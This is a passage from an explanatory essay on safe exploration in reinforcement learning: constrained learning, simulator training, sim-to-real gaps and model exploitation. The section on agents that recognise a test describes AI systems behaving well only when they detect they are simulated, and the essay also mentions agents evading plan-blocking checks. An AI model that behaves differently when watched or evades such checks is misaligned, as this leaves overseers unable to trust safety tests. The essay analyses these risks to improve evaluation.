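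The owner could lower the limit to one in a million, but the gap Δ can't be larger than the limit, so the 1/Δ² factor in SWEET's data requirement would be at least a trillion. Again, this is only an upper bound on the data needed, but a guarantee that may take a trillion times as many episodes is of no practical use.

Some researchers limit where the agent can go instead of limiting its average cost. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can safely reach it from the existing set and safely return. This rules out traps if the agent's assumptions about its surroundings are right. Wendl and colleagues list two open problems for their method: learning from a single run without resets, and limiting the probability of entering particular states. They point out that an earlier method with limits of this kind, by Wachi and colleagues (2023), depends on an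 emergency stop that works in any state, but a robot sliding on ice has no such stop.

The rink's owner can provide some of this protection physically. A speed governor that cuts the motor at 1 metre a second and a padded barrier both limit the damage from a slide, and neither depends on what the robot's model predicts. With both in place, a limit on average damage is a sensible way to control scrapes and bumps.

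## Training in a simulator before deployment

In a simulator, the robot can hit the rink's barrier at full speed without breaking anything. So it needs no speed governor or safe baseline policy, and it can learn from the kinds of crashes it must avoid after deployment.

### The safety argument

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) argues that an agent has fewer chances to cause a catastrophe if it does more of its exploring in simulation. In the paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. The paper says agents will probably always need some real-world exploration, because a simulator can't capture every complex situation. But an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world. The simulator could thus supply some of the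 knowledge of harm that designers have to give methods such as SWEET and ActSafe in advance.

LeCun (2022) argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that real trials are expensive and dangerous, so an agent should learn as much as it can by observation and keep trials to a minimum. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that a car skids if it takes a bend too fast, while a person can predict the skid from a general understanding of physics. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows it can be slippery. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that people imagine most outcomes instead of trying them all.

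In this version of the argument, the agent's own world model serves as the simulator. LeCun is less impressed by trial and error in virtual environments, writing that driving systems had been through millions of such trials by 2022 and were still far less reliable than people. Because recordings may not cover enough of a complex environment, LeCun suggests that an agent may also need curiosity, an intrinsic motivation to explore where its world model is inexact or uncertain. LeCun leaves open how much an agent can learn by watching and how much it can learn only by acting.

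### Three separate claims

People who recommend simulation for safety may be making any of three claims:

- Simulation prevents harm while the agent is training.
- It lets developers see failures before deployment.
- It produces an agent that does less harm once deployed.

Training in a simulator prevents harm almost by definition, since nothing in the simulator is real. But building the simulator can involve harm, because a simulator that learns from recordings what a crash looks like needs recordings of real crashes.

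Simulation can also reveal rare failures, because developers can run far more trials than they could in reality. Suppose the delivery robot fails on one trip in 10,000. A developer who watches 300 real trips has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, while 100,000 simulated trips should produce about ten. If N simulated trips produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the simulator is below about 3/N, but the rate on the street may differ.

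An online post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, suggests that developers could also catch failures early by blocking any plan that the agent's world model predicts will end in catastrophe. The post acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to evade such checks. The checks would also miss any danger that the world model fails to predict, such as a slide on black ice.

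To show that training in simulation makes a deployed agent safer, researchers need to test a simulator-trained agent in the real world against one trained another way. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls training in an isolated environment the most straightforward approach to safe exploration. But it argues that some risk of extremely harmful actions remains no matter how well the agent trains there, partly because the agent may keep exploring after deployment.

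### How simulators work

In a hand-built simulator, engineers specify the shapes and masses of objects and the equations that govern their motion. The policy chooses an action, the simulator calculates the next state, and a program scores the result. Over many episodes, a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers can run thousands of copies at once, and they can count every collision because the simulator tracks every object's exact position.

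A learned video simulator is a neural network that generates the next frames of a video when given an action. Engineers train it on recordings, so they don't have to describe each object by hand. But it usually produces only images, so they need other networks to judge whether a generated clip shows a success or a crash. The policy trains on these generated clips, which contain no evidence about the world beyond what was in the recordings.

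Engineers can also reconstruct a real scene from sensor data. *UniSim* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, uses a single recorded drive to build separate neural representations of the background and the moving vehicles. It can then generate what the car's cameras and laser scanner would have recorded from a different position, so engineers can send the car along a new path or add a vehicle that cuts in front of it. They can train or test a policy in such a scene as they would in a hand-built simulator. The recording doesn't show how far a car would slide on the street in winter, so engineers still have to supply the physics.

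### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) tests whether a robot arm can learn to avoid collisions inside a learned video simulator. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Its tasks include putting a bowl on a plate with an obstacle in the way. The policy first learns by imitating collision-free demonstrations, and then improves as follows:

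1. From one starting image, generate 16 candidate rollouts, with the policy choosing the actions and the video model predicting the frames that follow.
2. Use one network to score each predicted frame for task success, and average the scores to get the rollout's reward.
3. Use another network to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, and average the 16 riskiest steps to get the rollout's safety cost.
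4. Compare the 16 rollouts, and make the actions in the better ones more likely.

The researchers keep reward and cost separate until the last step, where each rollout gets the score

score = A_reward − η × A_cost

A_reward is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's reward exceeds the average of the 16, and A_cost is the same measure for its safety cost. The weight η rises when the average cost is above a limit of 0.2 and falls when it is below. If a rollout's reward is one standard deviation above average and its cost is two above, its score is 0.6 when η = 0.2, so the policy learns to favour it despite the risk. Raising η to 0.6 lowers the score to −0.2, and the policy learns to avoid it.

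A larger η isn't always safer in practice. On one task, the arm succeeded without a collision in 38% of episodes with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, and only 26% with 0.6, because at 0.6 it completed the task far less often. The limit also allows brief contact. If the arm is certain to touch an obstacle for three steps and has no risk at any other step, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit.

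The researchers compared SafeDojo with six other methods in a hand-built simulator. All the methods started from the same imitation policy. The last column averages the results for 16 tasks:

| Method | Training | Task success | Success without a collision | All episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| AEGIS | Imitation, plus a filter that corrects risky actions | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
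| PPO | Task reward, no world model | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% |
| SafeVLA | Task reward and safety cost, no world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| WMPO | Task reward in a world model | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| WoVR | Task reward in a world model | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| SafeDojo | Task reward and safety cost in a world model | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks without a collision, but it still hit something in 27% of episodes. It avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA, so most of its lead over that method came from finishing more tasks. Its contacts were shorter, averaging about 11 steps per episode against 16 for SafeVLA. With obstacles in places the policies hadn't trained on, the two methods completed almost the same share of tasks without a collision, at 49.6% and 49.5%, and SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often, in 75.9% of episodes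 against 73.8%.

The two methods that trained in a world model on task reward alone collided about as often as the imitation policy. This suggests that practising in a simulator doesn't make an agent safer unless the training penalises harm. A test on one task supports this, since removing SafeDojo's safety network reduced the rate of success without a collision from 48% to 38%.

Each method was also tested on real robot arms, with a box in the way, in ten attempts at each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed 38 of the 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. WoVR completed 33, but only 11 without contact, and SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without contact. This is encouraging evidence that safety training in a simulator can help a real robot, although 50 attempts is a small test. The results also don't show how often the arms hit the box in failed attempts.

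SafeDojo's video model and safety network learned about collisions in a hand-built simulator, so no real arm had to crash during training. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 750 simulated episodes with collisions and 750 without. The real arms contributed only collision-free demonstrations, 50 per task. The policy tries different ways of doing its task, but it gets no curiosity reward for visiting situations that the video model predicts badly.

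### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied training in a learned simulator to a much longer task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game at all during training. To find diamonds, a player first has to gather materials and make a series of tools. The whole task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier agent, DreamerV3, learned the task by playing the game, and that it succeeded within 100 million steps in every training run.

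The researchers trained a video world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trained a policy to imitate the task-relevant parts of the recordings. They improved this policy in imagined rollouts that started from recorded situations, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy. While training the policy, they added extra clips of successful play, but they didn't use those clips to train the world model's predictions, which might have become too optimistic. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in robot models trained only on successes.

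In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. The best competing agent that learned only by imitation, built on a large vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. So practice in imagination can improve on imitation, but Dreamer 4 completed the full task, finding a diamond, in only 0.7% of games.

Hafner and colleagues also checked the simulator by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model often added large structures that nobody had built. This test is useful to developers because a person can try unusual actions and notice when the simulator responds wrongly.

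Most videos don't include a record of the actions taken, so in another experiment the researchers trained the model on all the footage but gave it the player's actions for only 100 hours. By one measure of image accuracy, the model still achieved 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. If this holds for robots, a company might need only a small set of action logs to make use of a much larger collection of ordinary video.

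Hafner and colleagues argue for training in a simulator partly because running a half-trained robot can be unsafe. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned a long task without being run partway through training. But they measured items collected and time taken, not injuries or damage, so the results don't show whether the finished agent was safer. The agent trained on task rewards, with no reward for curiosity. The researchers also trained a world model on video of real robots, and people could steer an imagined arm in it to pick up objects. However, the researchers tested Dreamer 4's policies only in Minecraft.

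### Teaching safe behaviour inside a learned simulator

A person can also explore the simulator on the agent's behalf. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this with a car-racing game in which driving on the grass counts as unsafe. Their method, DROPJ, works as follows:

1. Train a world model on recorded drives, 600 in this case.
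2. Have a person drive inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, leaving the road on purpose in some of them.
3. Show the person pairs of short clips from these drives and ask whether each clip is safe. If both are, ask which is better.
4. Train a reward model on the answers, and let the car use it to plan with the world model.

When only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1, meaning the person fully prefers it. When both are safe, the better one gets only 0.75, so the reward model learns more strongly from judgements about safety than about speed. The person answered 500 of these questions in about 66 minutes.

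The car never entered an unsafe state during this training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning in the game itself. In ten test drives, the car slowed down for bends and left the road significantly less often than cars trained on preferences without the safety questions, but it tended to score lower. When a second person answered the questions, the resulting car never touched the grass and averaged 2,086 points. The ordinary agent averaged about 2,800, but it had access to the game's scoring system.

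The world model still needed examples of bad driving, so some of the original recordings included deliberate mistakes. For real machines, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest recording controlled failures, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The method also depends on accurate answers. When the researchers deliberately corrupted answers about clips that included unsafe driving, the car became unsafe once more than about 15% of those answers were wrong.

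Kazantzidis and colleagues compared this approach with ReQueST, an earlier method closer to curiosity. ReQueST generates clips meant to teach the reward model something new, rather than to reveal errors in the world model. Each clip took more than three minutes to generate, so the person spent up to four hours waiting. Five minutes of human driving gave more varied clips and a better-performing car, although the difference in scores was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). In this game, someone who knew what dangerous driving looks like explored more efficiently than the algorithm. The racing game stood in for the real world throughout, and the researchers leave tests on physical robots to later work.

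### Software agents

An AI agent that operates websites can also do damage while it learns, for example by placing an order or deleting a file. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) presents DreamGym, which lets such agents practise on simulated software. A language model takes the place of the website. It receives the agent's action and some similar past interactions, reasons about what would happen, then describes the next page and assigns a reward.

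DreamGym also creates new tasks based on those where the agent's results vary most. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time but only 0.09 when it succeeds nine times out of ten. DreamGym therefore favours tasks that are neither easy nor hopeless, much as a reward for learning progress does. This is closer to curiosity than anything in SafeDojo or Dreamer 4, but it selects tasks that are useful for training the agent rather than tasks that reveal the simulator's errors.

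On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, DreamGym beat other training methods by more than 30%. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was practical but resource-intensive, agents trained only on synthetic experience did about as well as agents trained in the real environments. These results measure completed tasks, not harmful actions along the way, so they support DreamGym as a way to avoid resource-intensive or risky practice but don't show that its agents act more safely.

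### Use by driving and robotics companies

Robotics companies already train some physical skills entirely in simulation. Figure's 2025 announcement, *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the company taught a humanoid robot to walk using thousands of simulated robots with slightly different bodies. These robots practised on varied terrain and experienced trips, slips and shoves. The resulting policy worked on real robots without further training. The simulated robots were learning a task and received no reward for curiosity, and the announcement doesn't compare the policy's safety with that of one trained another way.

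Self-driving car companies also use simulators to test software before it reaches the road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving. When the software replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The study measured safety directly and used real events, but it simulated the software's responses and their consequences.

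In 2026 Waymo also announced a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for events its cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It builds on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind, so it can draw on footage from outside Waymo's fleet. Engineers can use the simulator to test whether the driving software recognises such a hazard and how it responds.

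## What an agent learns from a wrong simulator

The last premise of the safety argument is that what an agent learns in a practice environment also holds in the real world. For example, Waymo's engineers can learn how their software reacts to a simulated elephant, but the result is useful only to the extent that real elephants look and move like the simulated one.

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the world behaves. Hand-built simulators have wrong values for settings such as the friction of ice, and they omit details such as motor delays or dirt on the camera. Learned simulators are wrong mainly where they had little training data.

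The direction of an error matters for safety. If the simulated ice has twice the friction of real ice, the delivery robot starts braking about 1.1 metres from the kerb but needs about 2 metres to stop on the real street, so it stops almost a metre into the road. If the simulated ice has half the real friction, the robot starts braking more than 4 metres from the kerb and loses a little time.

### Model exploitation

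Training favours plans that the simulator overestimates. Suppose the robot compares 100 plans that would each earn 50 points on the street, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan with the highest estimate will seem to earn about 75 points. If the robot searches through 10,000 such plans, the best-looking one will seem to earn about 89 points but will still earn 50 on the street. *Model exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well by using errors in the model or simulator in which it trained, and a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

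*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the classic demonstration of an agent exploiting errors in its simulator. The agent played a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of random play, then trained the policy entirely in the model's imagined rollouts, which they called a dream. The policy found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting. It survived for 2,086 steps on average in the dream but only 193 in the actual game, where an agent that moved at random survived for 210.

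In that version of the dream, the model's predictions had very little randomness. Ha and Schmidhuber added more, so a trick that relied on one error no longer worked reliably. With the best setting, the policy scored 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the game. They also proposed rewarding the agent for exploring parts of the actual game that its model predicted badly, which would provide data to correct the dream. Liu and colleagues' filter, a more recent defence against the same problem, keeps unreliable rollouts out of the policy's training.

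Curiosity could make an agent exploit a simulator's errors more. If two simulated objects overlap by mistake, the software that calculates their motion may fling them apart at high speed. The result is hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep causing it, although nothing like it happens on a real street.

### Predicted videos and real runs

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely seven learned video simulators matched reality. They recorded real runs in which robots or human hands picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water or opened drawers. They then gave each simulator the first image of a run and the exact sequence of movements, and compared the video it generated with the recording.

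The test contains 335 runs, just under ten hours in all. Most last about two minutes and include several attempts at the task, of which about 40% failed. For each attempt, a vision-language model checked short statements about the real result, such as whether the gripper held the green cup, against the last predicted image. Two other scores measure whether the arm and the objects were in the right place and whether they looked right. The overall score is the average of all three, and each runs from 0 to 100:

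| Simulator | Tested on | Correct outcome, first 30 s | Correct outcome, whole run | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | AgiBot G2 robot | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | AgiBot G2 robot | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | AgiBot G2 robot | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | AgiBot G2 robot | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | AgiBot G2 robot | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
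| JointControlVideo | Human hands | 55.5 | 56.3 | 44.4 | 29.4 |
| OSCAR | Human hands | 53.2 | 48.9 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| Cosmos 3 | Human hands | 47.5 | 30.2 | 34.5 | 17.0 |

Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the simulators for the AgiBot robot but not for human hands, so the two groups of scores aren't comparable. The outcome scores may also overstate the simulators' accuracy. Some statements describe objects that nobody moved during an attempt, and a simulator can get those right by leaving the objects where they were.

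All five simulators of the same robot had lower overall scores over two minutes than over the first ten seconds. GE-Sim 2.0 fell from 86 to 63, while the other four finished between 27 and 35. Cosmos 3 was second for the first minute, then fell behind IRASim.

The simulators were much better at tracking the arm than the object it was handling. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot robot, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm position and 29.1 for object position, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All the simulators had this gap in every setting. The arm's movement follows almost directly from the commands, whereas the object's movement depends on grip, contact and friction. In one example, the predicted arm moved correctly but left a drawer open that the real arm had closed. A simulator of the delivery robot could similarly show the wheels locking at the right moment but be wrong about how far the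 robot slides.

Part of GE-Sim 2.0's lead may come from its design, which draws the arm's commanded position onto each image. But its developers had also trained it on an earlier robot from the same company. When Duan and colleagues tested the simulators on a different two-armed robot, GE-Sim 2.0's lead over the next best simulator shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

### Failures that look like successes

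In one example from Duan and colleagues, a real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the simulator showed a successful grasp. Their outcome score counts all wrong results alike, so it doesn't show how often this kind of error happened.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this error directly in *MiraBench* and called it *optimism bias*. They altered actions that should succeed so that the actions should fail, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and counted how often each simulator predicted the failure. Nine of the 12 simulator configurations predicted it less than half the time, and the worst two predicted it only 13% of the time. The researchers didn't run the altered actions on a real robot, so the test relies on their judgement that the actions would fail.

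The likely cause is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Yang and colleagues suggest that a simulator trained on them in effect multiplies two factors:

probability of a future ∝ (how usual it is in this scene) × (how well it fits the action)

Suppose that late braking on ice always ends in a slide, but 99% of the robot's recorded stops went well. From the few bad stops, the simulator has learned only that late braking multiplies the odds of a slide by 20. The odds of a slide against a good stop are then 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 to 0.99, so the simulator still gives a good stop a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.20), or about 83%.

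Further training on successful runs can strengthen the bias. In one simulator with two billion parameters, this training raised the rate of completed tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures the simulator predicted from 49% to 23%. The simulator had seldom shown a completed task before the training, so some of its earlier success at predicting failures may have come from generally poor predictions. A version seven times as large predicted only 13% of the failures, both before and after the training.

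Adding real failures to a simulator's training data helps a great deal. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, replayed 50 recorded clips of a robot arm handling objects, including 20 that had ended in failure. A simulator fine-tuned on expert demonstrations wrongly predicted success in 11 of the 20 failed clips. When its training also included the robot's own attempts, both successful and failed, it did so in only one. It wrongly predicted failure in four of the 30 successful clips, up from two, which is a small drawback if the purpose is safety. Xu and colleagues also saw an improvement when they trained on failures.

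A simulator can follow real events closely and still overestimate how often an agent succeeds. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) reports that its video model matched the progress of real runs well but consistently showed higher success rates.

Optimism bias is especially harmful in a simulator meant for safety training. A policy gets no penalty for collisions that the simulator doesn't show, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. If the dangerous action is also faster, the policy will learn to prefer it. If developers then test the policy in the same simulator, they will find few collisions. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of such a test depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the policy. If developers train both on the same successful demonstrations, both can miss the same danger. SafeDojo reduces this risk by training its video model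 on equal numbers of episodes with and without collisions.

### Missing tests of the benefit to robots

More accurate predictions don't necessarily make a robot better at its work. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks, or standard tests, to see which could settle whether they do. Of these, 113 run a policy and measure its success at a task, 43 score predictions that no robot acts on, and only four turn a prediction into actions and score the result.

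Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare a policy that uses a world model with one that goes straight from observations to actions. Jena and colleagues therefore conclude that current benchmarks can't show whether world models give robots an advantage. They also found that almost no benchmark measures how well a model predicts *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened after a different action. The delivery robot needs this kind of prediction every time it decides whether to brake now or a second later.

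Individual studies compare the two kinds of policy, but each uses its own tasks and measures. A standard test of the safety argument would have to count harm as well as task success, because a robot can complete more deliveries while also hitting more people.

### Varying the simulator's physics

Engineers seldom know the right settings, so they often train a policy in many simulators at once. *Domain randomisation* varies friction, mass and other settings between episodes, so the policy has to cope with all of them. Figure used this method when it gave its simulated humanoids slightly different bodies.

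The method is weak on safety because it usually limits only the average harm across the simulators. Suppose the delivery robot trains on ten kinds of ice and must slide into the road on at most 5% of trips. If it never slides into the road on nine kinds but does so on 40% of trips on the tenth, it averages 4%, which meets the limit. If the real street has the tenth kind of ice, the robot will slide into the road on 40% of its trips there.

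As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for uncertainty. They start from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + k × average gap between the simulators and the world

The constant k depends on how sharply future cost can change with the state. Nobody can measure the gap without real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement among the simulators as a substitute. At each step, the method runs the same action in several simulators with different settings and calculates

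adjusted cost = cost + λ × variance of the predicted next states

Engineers then train the policy as usual, but keep the adjusted cost within the limit.

For example, if a whole stop is treated as a single step, four simulators with friction coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 predict stopping distances of 2.04, 1.02, 0.68 and 0.34 metres from 2 metres a second. The variance of these predictions is about 0.4 square metres. Stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed, so from 0.5 metres a second the variance is 256 times smaller. A policy that is penalized for this variance learns to slow down where the friction is uncertain.

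As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, and it kept both within their safety limits without any real-world practice. Plain domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but broke them badly on the real machines. The car trained with SPiDR also did better at its task, because the one trained with plain domain randomisation often overshot its target. The four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling, while a rival method designed for uncertain physics succeeded in only about 12%. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small, with five trials for each policy on the car and ten on the four-legged robot.

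As and colleagues prove that the policy will be safe in the world if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real gap. But the variance may be small where the gap is large. If all the simulators assume a level pavement, they will agree on a wrong prediction about a stop on a kerb that slopes towards the road. Ensembles of learned models have the same weakness. SPiDR also steers the policy away from situations where the simulators disagree, which is the opposite of curiosity, so the robot becomes safer without finding out which simulator was right.

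### Curiosity about the simulator's errors

A few real trials can tell the robot which simulator is right, provided that it chooses them well. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, developed a method for choosing them:

1. List the simulator's unknown settings, such as an object's mass or friction.
2. In simulation, train an exploration policy to find the movements that reveal most about those settings.
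3. Run that policy once in the real world.
4. Adjust the settings until the simulator reproduces what happened.
5. Train the task policy in the corrected simulator and use it on the real robot.

Curiosity can help an agent correct errors in its simulator. The agent gets a reward for actions whose results would help it choose between possible simulators, even if those actions don't help with the task.

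The method measures how much an action reveals by its *Fisher information*. With one unknown setting and one noisy measurement, this is

information = (change in the result per unit change in the setting)² / (measurement error)²

and the error of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than 1/√information. Suppose the true friction is 0.1 and the robot measures its stopping distance with an error of 1 centimetre. If it brakes from 0.1 metres a second, it learns the friction only to within about 0.2, which can't distinguish ice from much grippier ground. From 0.5 metres a second, it learns the friction to within about 0.008. The corrected simulator then predicts a stop from 2 metres a second to within about 16 centimetres. Cruising without braking reveals almost nothing.

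The method works because an agent can still learn how to explore from a simulator that is too inaccurate for the task. Memmel and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to hit a ball to a particular spot. The arm can't choose the right force without knowing the ball's mass, but it can learn the mass by hitting the ball in almost any direction.

ASID was tested on two tasks with a real robot arm. In the first, the arm had to balance a rod whose weight distribution was unknown. It succeeded in six of nine attempts after one exploratory run, while a policy trained with domain randomisation failed in all nine. In the second, the arm had to slide a puck into a target zone on a waxed board. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts with ASID and three of ten with domain randomisation. The choice of exploratory movements mattered. In a simulated version of the ball task, ASID succeeded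 28% of the time, compared with 11% when the arm explored at random.

One exploratory run was enough because only a few settings were unknown, whereas a curious agent that learns a whole world model from scratch has far more to find out. Adjusting only a few settings also limits what ASID can correct. If the simulator treats friction as constant, but real ice becomes more slippery as it melts, no value of the friction setting will be right. ASID's formula also contains no penalty for danger. In the braking example, information grows with the fourth power of speed, so the method would choose the fastest slide available. On a real pavement, engineers would have to combine ASID with a safety limit like the one the robot used to raise its speed gradually.

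### Later ways to correct a simulator

A real trial can be informative without showing which of the simulator's settings are wrong. If a robot has twice the expected load and twice the expected braking force, it will stop in the expected distance, so a test of braking alone can't reveal either error. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) favour movements that separate the effects of different settings. In simulated tests with walking and flying robots, their method had 39.6% less error in its estimates than the best earlier method that chose its own trials. They also tested it on a real humanoid.

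Some errors lie in the simulator's equations rather than its settings. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes NeRD, which replaces the simulator's calculations of motion and contact with a learned model that engineers can fine-tune on real data. The survey also reports that another method, ASAP, helped a real humanoid follow agile movements more accurately than adjusting the simulator's settings did. Engineers may therefore need more flexible corrections than ASID allows, and these usually require more data.

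Any correction can also become outdated as the policy changes. *GroundedDream* (2026) corrects a video simulator by comparing its rollouts with real recordings that have the same starting image, instruction and actions, then freezes the simulator before training the policy. As the policy improves, it may start taking actions that none of the recordings cover, and the simulator's errors on those actions would remain.

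Guo and colleagues instead alternate between real and imagined practice. In each of two rounds, their robot arm made 50 real attempts at each kind of task, the researchers used these to correct the simulator, and the policy then practised in 500 imagined attempts per task. Its success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the two rounds. This supports a weaker form of the fifth premise, in which lessons from a simulator hold in the world as long as real trials keep correcting it. However, the arm's failures did little harm, whereas a car can't safely crash repeatedly to collect data.

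### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent can tell that it is in a simulator and behaves differently there, better physics won't solve the problem. Agents built on large language models are a particular concern because they may notice signs that a scenario is artificial. Suppose a newer model misbehaves less often than an older one in a simulated scenario, but also states more often in its output that the situation is a test. It may misbehave less because its conduct is better, because it recognizes the test, or both.

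Researchers can't rely on a model's visible reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test, because that reasoning may leave out some of what affects the model's behaviour.

The delivery robot's policy is much simpler and has no concept of a test, but it could still learn to behave differently in a simulator. Suppose engineers penalise collisions in simulation and then fine-tune the policy for speed on real streets, where collisions are too rare to affect the training. The policy may learn to drive carefully when it sees clean, simulated images and fast when it sees grainy ones from a real camera.

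A small calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. After 100,000 simulated trips without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate is normally 3 in 100,000. Now suppose the agent recognises the simulator on a fraction q of trips and never fails on those, while on the rest it behaves as it would on the street. Even if the simulated physics is perfect, the limit on its failure rate on the street becomes

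3 / (100,000 × (1 − q))

If q is 0.99, the limit is 0.3%, or 100 times as high. If the agent always recognises the simulator, the test sets no limit. Developers usually don't know q, and they can't find it by running more trips of the same kind.

Making the simulator more realistic removes some of the clues that it is a simulator, but any remaining sim-to-real gap could still reveal this to the agent. A capable agent could search for the gap. The actions ASID would choose to measure how slippery the ice is could also show an agent whether the ice is real.

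Failures in a simulator are still useful evidence because they give developers a specific problem to investigate before deployment. A long run without failures is much weaker evidence of safety unless developers have reason to think the agent would behave the same way on the street.

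## The case for learning by acting in the real world

If the delivery robot learned on the street, the ice would always have the right friction. The robot also couldn't behave well in practice and badly in service, because practice and service would be the same thing. But its mistakes would be real too. Some researchers think agents have to learn this way anyway, because no amount of preparation can teach them enough. Their argument has four premises:

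1. The world contains more than any agent can model, so every finished world model is wrong somewhere.
2. The world keeps changing after deployment, partly because people respond to the agent.
3. Real consequences reveal errors that nobody thought to put in a simulator.
4. Agents can learn from those consequences at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, an agent that stops learning when it is deployed will become less and less suited to its surroundings. According to *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), developers typically end training before deployment and then run a fixed policy, even though they can't foresee how the agent will need to change.

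### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human writing and examples. Human data can teach an agent only what people already believe, including their mistakes. For example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events as the work of spirits. People corrected such mistakes by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents will have to do the same.

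They therefore want rewards to come from measured consequences. A health assistant would earn reward when its user's sleep and resting heart rate improve, whether or not an expert would have approved of its advice. It would also have a world model that predicts the effects of its suggestions, and would keep correcting that model as results came in.

Much of Silver and Sutton's evidence comes from settings where mistakes do no harm. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs exactly. This is good evidence that agents can learn a great deal by acting, but we can infer little from it about acting on a street. Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents trained in simulators did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

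They don't reject simulation or curiosity either. They imagine a science agent that runs simulations and then suggests real experiments, and they expect new methods of real-world exploration. They disagree with Yang and LeCun mainly about how much of an agent's experience should be real.

### The big world hypothesis

The case for the first premise comes from Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024), which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't perceive the whole state or store the best action for every state, so it has to approximate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the hypothesis at length.

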